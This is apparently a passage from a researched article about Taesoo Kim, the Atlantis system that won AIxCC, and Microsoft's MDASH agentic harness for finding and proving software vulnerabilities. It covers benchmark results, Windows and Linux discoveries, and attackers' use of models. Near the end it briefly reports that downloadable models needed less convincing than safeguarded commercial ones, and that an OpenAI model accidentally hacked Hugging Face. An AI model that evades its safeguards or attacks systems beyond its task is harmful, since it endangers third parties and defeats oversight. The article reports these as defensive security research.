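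The evidence for robustness is the strongest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability accounts for most of the gap in scores. Atlantis scored in all seven phases of the contest, while Trail of Bits and Theori kept up at first but stalled after the third and fourth. The likely trigger was Wireshark, a program for analyzing network traffic, whose compiled files took up about a terabyte and could fill a system's disks. But Atlantis produced nothing on the tasks for Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, and its 30-minute limit for patching was too short for at least one Wireshark vulnerability because building the program took most of that time.

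Many of the vulnerabilities did not require advanced techniques. Under laboratory conditions, ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63. Given a working PoV for each, a simple patching agent from Atlantis fixed 31, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, fixed 33. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied these methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

This supports the team's decision to keep fuzzing, but is weaker evidence for its more elaborate tools. Atlantis was one of two systems with directed fuzzing, which steers a fuzzer toward a chosen part of the code. Neither system found any vulnerabilities in recent code changes that the systems without directed fuzzing had missed. Language models made a clearer difference. Six of the systems each found 7 to 16 vulnerabilities that ordinary fuzzing missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the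 models. They did not test the systems with individual parts switched off, so nobody knows how much the ensembles or concolic execution contributed to Team Atlanta's win.

Patching remained the weakest part. Human reviewers rejected many of the two simple agents' patches that had passed every automatic check, including 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the other agent's. Atlantis did better, but 16% of its submitted patches were wrong. The study was a runner-up for the distinguished paper award at USENIX Security 2026, according to Georgia Tech.

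### Prize money and open source

Team Atlanta gave half of its $4 million prize to SSLab to pay for scholarships, research on autonomous security systems, and running Atlantis continuously on open-source projects. Yun and HyungSeok Han, another team member, gave 150 million won of their winnings to KAIST, according to KAIST (2025). Kim said that four of his doctoral students were starting a company to check smart contracts with similar methods. He and several teammates later joined Microsoft.

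All finalists had to release their systems as open source. Kim said Samsung began using the released version of Atlantis on its own projects right after the contest. Most other people found the code hard to use because it required a large cloud installation and a budget that few had. The team therefore started work on a version for a single workstation.

SSLab also develops OSS-CRS, an open-source project to make cyber reasoning systems easier to use and combine outside the contest. Kim wanted these systems to share a common interface so developers could run them through Google's OSS-Fuzz service. Zhang and colleagues note that putting the teams' techniques on one platform would also let researchers measure what each contributes.

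## Microsoft, MDASH and his case that defenders can win

Kim joined Microsoft with several other members of Team Atlanta some months after they won AIxCC. In an interview with Microsoft after the team's bug-finding system, MDASH, was announced on May 12, 2026, he said he had arrived about six months earlier. Microsoft had already patched the first bugs found with MDASH in April, so he probably joined between November 2025 and early 2026.

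The team had considered several companies, but Kim said Microsoft stood out because it owns both Windows and GitHub, one of the world's largest collections of code. He also thought industry had caught up with universities in research and had more data, computing power and engineers. In six months, his team went from a design to a system ready for everyday use.

Kim's Microsoft author page lists him as vice president for security research, on leave from Georgia Tech. He leads the company's new FORGE Labs (Frontier Offensive Research & Generative Exploitation), which aims to automate all of a vulnerability researcher's work.

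### How MDASH works

MDASH is the codename of Microsoft's multi-model agentic scanning harness. "Harness" here means the software that directs the language models, not a fuzzing harness. The May announcement, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, describes five stages:

1. Prepare: MDASH indexes the source code and studies past changes to work out where an attacker's input could enter.
2. Scan: agents examine the code and report possible vulnerabilities, with their reasoning and evidence.
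3. Validate: other agents argue about whether an attacker could reach and use each one.
4. Dedupe: MDASH merges reports of the same flaw, for example when one patch would fix them all.
5. Prove: an agent writes an input meant to trigger the flaw and runs the program on it, if the type of bug allows this.

MDASH has more than 100 specialized agents. Kim explained that a general agent told to find bugs spends a long time working out what counts as one. It does much better when shown a past vulnerability and asked to find similar ones. Asking for many types of bug in a single prompt distracts the model, so each agent looks for one type. To create new agents, the team looks for bugs found in practice that the existing agents missed.

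Kim said that a general model, which always runs alongside the specialists, catches more than half of the bugs. He described those bugs as relatively shallow and said that the specialists find others that MDASH would otherwise miss.

The debate in the validate stage comes from Kim's experience reporting bugs. Developers often replied that the behavior was intended because they had documented it, even when the program had crashed. One agent therefore plays a developer who defends the code, and another plays an exploit writer who argues that the flaw is worth fixing. If the agents cannot agree, they vote, and MDASH marks the finding as less certain and checks it more thoroughly.

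A proof for a PDF viewer would be a PDF file that crashes the viewer. Some proofs require knowledge that general models lack, so Microsoft's experts can add plugins. One plugin, for the Windows component that manages log files, can build a log file to test a suspected flaw.

Kim said that AIxCC had influenced everything the team did at Microsoft. MDASH's prove stage produces what the contest called a PoV. Atlantis used several specialized agents to write patches, and MDASH applies the same idea to finding bugs. Both systems remove duplicates and combine language models with conventional tools. The debate seems to be new, since a working PoV settled such arguments in the contest.

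### Tests on known bugs

Microsoft first tested MDASH on vulnerabilities that people already knew about:

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| StorageDrive, a sample driver used in Microsoft job interviews | Find 21 planted vulnerabilities | All 21, with no false alarms |
| Windows log-file driver | Find 28 vulnerabilities confirmed over five years, in code from before the patches | 96% |
| Windows networking driver | The same, with 7 vulnerabilities | 100% |
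| CyberGym, May 2026 | Trigger 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source projects, given the code and a description of each | 88.45% |
| CyberGym, June 2026 | The same | 96.55%, counting any crash |

Microsoft had never published StorageDrive, so the models are unlikely to have seen its bugs in training. But StorageDrive is a practice exercise, and the result comes from a single run.

The other four results are retrospective. Microsoft acknowledged that its Windows figures show only that MDASH would have been useful in the past, not how many bugs it will find in the future. The results also call for caution because the team built the specialized agents from past vulnerabilities and their patches, and Microsoft did not say whether it had excluded the ones in the test. The log-file result also depended partly on the plugin written for that component.

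CyberGym is easier than a real search in one respect, because the system is given a description of the bug. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* explains that the June score also counts crashes caused by a bug other than the one described. Microsoft did not say whether the May score counted them too, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

MDASH failed on 52 tasks in June. In 34 of them, it could not produce a working proof, often because the program accepted only complicated file formats such as fonts or video. In 8, the scan missed the bug. In the other 10, the scan found it, but the validating agents dismissed it as a false alarm.

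### New bugs in Windows, Linux and Rust

New discoveries are better evidence of what MDASH can do. In May, Microsoft announced 16 Windows vulnerabilities that its engineers had found with MDASH, including four the company rated critical. Attackers could reach most of them over a network without logging in. Microsoft presented all 16 as part of that day's security update, but by its own account it had already patched two of the critical ones in April.

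Both were memory management mistakes. In one, the networking code released its reference to a piece of memory and then used that memory again. In the other, which involved six source files, two parts of a program each treated the same memory as their own, and both released it. In both cases, an important clue was that other code in Windows did the same job correctly, so an agent had to compare distant parts of the program.

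Microsoft listed ten more vulnerabilities in June, and by July it was deploying MDASH across Windows, according to Endicott's *Microsoft is using AI to find Windows vulnerabilities before attackers do* (2026). In October, Kim's *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research* (2026) described extending the work from Windows to the Linux kernel. By then, FORGE Lab had found 140 Windows flaws in five months, and Microsoft had patched 52 of them, according to Qué!'s *La IA de Microsoft caza 140 fallos de Windows en cinco meses* (2026). ADSLZone's *Microsoft ya usa la inteligencia artificial para proteger Windows* (2026) reported that proving a Linux bug caused a crash cost $3.61 on average in model use, a figure that excludes people's time.

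In November, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) gave the results for Linux. FORGE Lab had sent 59 reports to the kernel's developers, who had merged 38 fixes. The reports led to 33 CVEs, which are numbered entries in a public catalog of vulnerabilities. For eight flaws, the researchers demonstrated exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. This is the strongest evidence for MDASH so far, because the bugs were new, the code had already been heavily examined, and people outside Microsoft accepted the fixes.

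The lab has also returned to Rust. Yechan Bae, Rudra's first author, now works there. In *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, Bae (2026) describes using Hyenas, a research version of MDASH, to find memory-safety bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries. Some of the bugs let code with no "unsafe" parts break Rust's guarantees.

### The system or the model?

Georgia Tech's *Taesoo Kim in Tech Times* quotes Kim as saying, "The model is one input. The system is the product." The best model changes every few months, and he wants to use several at once and choose the right one for each job. With MDASH, Microsoft can test a new model by changing one setting while keeping its plugins and agents.

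The CyberGym results offer some support. Between May and June, Microsoft kept the same models and improved the rest of MDASH, mainly the prepare and scan stages. MDASH then solved about 122 more tasks, although the scoring rule may account for some of them. Microsoft then tried newer models on the 52 remaining tasks, and they solved between 19 and 23.

One of those 52 shows how much the model can matter. The older model had found a real bug but described it only as a risk "if" some other code released the memory, and the validating agents rejected it. GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, identified the exact line that released the memory, which gave the agents something concrete to check.

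These numbers don't show whether the model or the system around it matters more, because Microsoft gave the newer models only the tasks that everything else had failed and did not test them without MDASH. Work by others suggests that strong models need less support than Kim's slogan implies. Forescout, a security company, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities without complex prompts. Since a general model also finds most of MDASH's bugs, the surrounding system may matter most for finding deeper bugs and checking the models' findings.

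Kim still values conventional program analysis. To work out which functions call which, a language model must read all the source code, which is very expensive. Older tools do this quickly and cheaply, so MDASH gives the tools' results to its agents. Microsoft plans to connect MDASH to Google's OSS-Fuzz service to help with the proofs MDASH cannot yet produce.

Kim says some bugs remain hard for AI agents. One kind is the side channel, in which a program leaks secrets indirectly, for instance through how long it takes to run. To find one, an agent has to reason about the program's performance as well as its code. Another kind occurs when a program violates a formal specification. Kim thinks models struggle to compare very precise rules with messier code. He also wants MDASH to analyze programs, such as many Windows device drivers, without their source code.

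### Finding bugs before release

Kim believes AI could end attackers' long-standing advantage. "This is the first time where the defender might win this game," he told Microsoft. Developers can search new software for vulnerabilities before they release it and attackers can examine it. Kim believes a system like MDASH can help eliminate all of those vulnerabilities, and thinks it possible, or even probable, that attackers will eventually lose. Microsoft's *From capability to responsibility* (2026) is more guarded, calling a secure digital ecosystem "within reach but … not automatic".

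Early access is an advantage for a company such as Microsoft, which has the source code of Windows. Its developers can run MDASH on their laptops, and many teams scan their code automatically before a release. Open-source projects have less of a head start because they usually develop their code in public.

But the scan has to find nearly every flaw, because an attacker may need only one that it missed. MDASH missed one of the 28 old bugs in the log-file driver, and others might remain among the kinds of bugs that Kim lists as hard.

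Outsiders also continue to find flaws in Microsoft's products. Endicott (2026) writes in *Microsoft paid $20 million to security researchers in biggest-ever bug bounty payout* that the company paid security researchers a record $20 million, partly because AI tools had increased the number of reports. Much of that software probably came out before MDASH existed, so the reports show how much older code still needs checking, not that scanning before release fails.

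### Patching and old software

Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. By October, Microsoft had patched just over a third of the 140 Windows flaws. Some of the rest were probably recent discoveries, but in *An AI bug hunt leaves months of work for the security team*, Friesen (2026) also pointed to the checking and repair that followed the lab's Linux search.

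The Linux kernel's developers face this problem on a larger scale. In July 2026 they published 432 CVEs in two days. Jan Schaumann, chief information security architect at internet company Akamai, argued that reviewing and patching each one was becoming impractical, according to SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026). He suggested that organizations update all their machines every week instead, but acknowledged that large ones have lengthy testing and contractual obligations. Schaumann's objection also applies to Kim's argument, though he was not replying to Kim.

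The number of CVEs somewhat overstates the danger, because almost any kernel bug that could affect security can receive one. AI is also starting to help fix bugs. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said that AI fixes drove most of the progress in a recent version of the kernel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. One part of the kernel had more AI-written fixes than bug reports.

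Kim's answer is to automate repair as well. His team is working on agents that turn a proven vulnerability into a working exploit, which would show how serious the flaw is and provide an objective test for the patch. A patch that stops the exploit could still be wrong in other ways, as many patches in the AIxCC study were. Even a perfect patch does not solve Schaumann's problem of getting it onto thousands of machines.

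The argument is weakest for old software that nobody updates. Code can survive for decades and appear in many versions of a product. *From Y2K to Patch Tuesday 2025*, a history of bugs in old Windows code, includes two flaws that a researcher found by reading leaked source code from an earlier Windows kernel. Microsoft patched both in 2016, and attackers exploited one. Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its patch and look for it on machines that never received the update. Kim did not discuss such machines in the interview, and scanning new software before release does not protect them.

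### Attackers with the same models

Attackers can use language models too. In *To the Frontier and Back Again*, McIntosh (2026) started with an empty directory and a goal, and leading models found a previously unknown Windows vulnerability in 76 minutes with some human help. Models that anyone can download also found it. One of them, GLM, needed no help, and most of the others needed only a hint.

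Defenders sometimes get better models first. Microsoft takes part in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses a non-public model, and in a similar OpenAI cybersecurity program. McIntosh's results suggest that such a lead may not last. McIntosh also found that downloadable models took much less convincing to do the work than the leading commercial ones, which have stronger safeguards.

The journalist Sourav Rudra (2026) reported in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that Linux's developers now handle AI-found bugs in public. They changed their rules because so many people find the same bugs with AI that secrecy mainly delays the fix.

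Models can also carry out whole attacks. In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) wrote that expert assessments and benchmarks had suggested leading models could do this even before the company hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Attackers may also need less expertise. Half of the models Forescout tested could write working exploits on their own, and the company concluded that inexperienced attackers could develop exploits with the best models.

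Kim accepted that attackers would have powerful AI and called the prospect scary at first, but he expected defenders to benefit more in the long run because they can act before software is released. He also suggested making released software harder for language models to analyze, for example with misleading names or more complicated code. This might slow attackers, but he offered it as a research problem for students, not a working defense.
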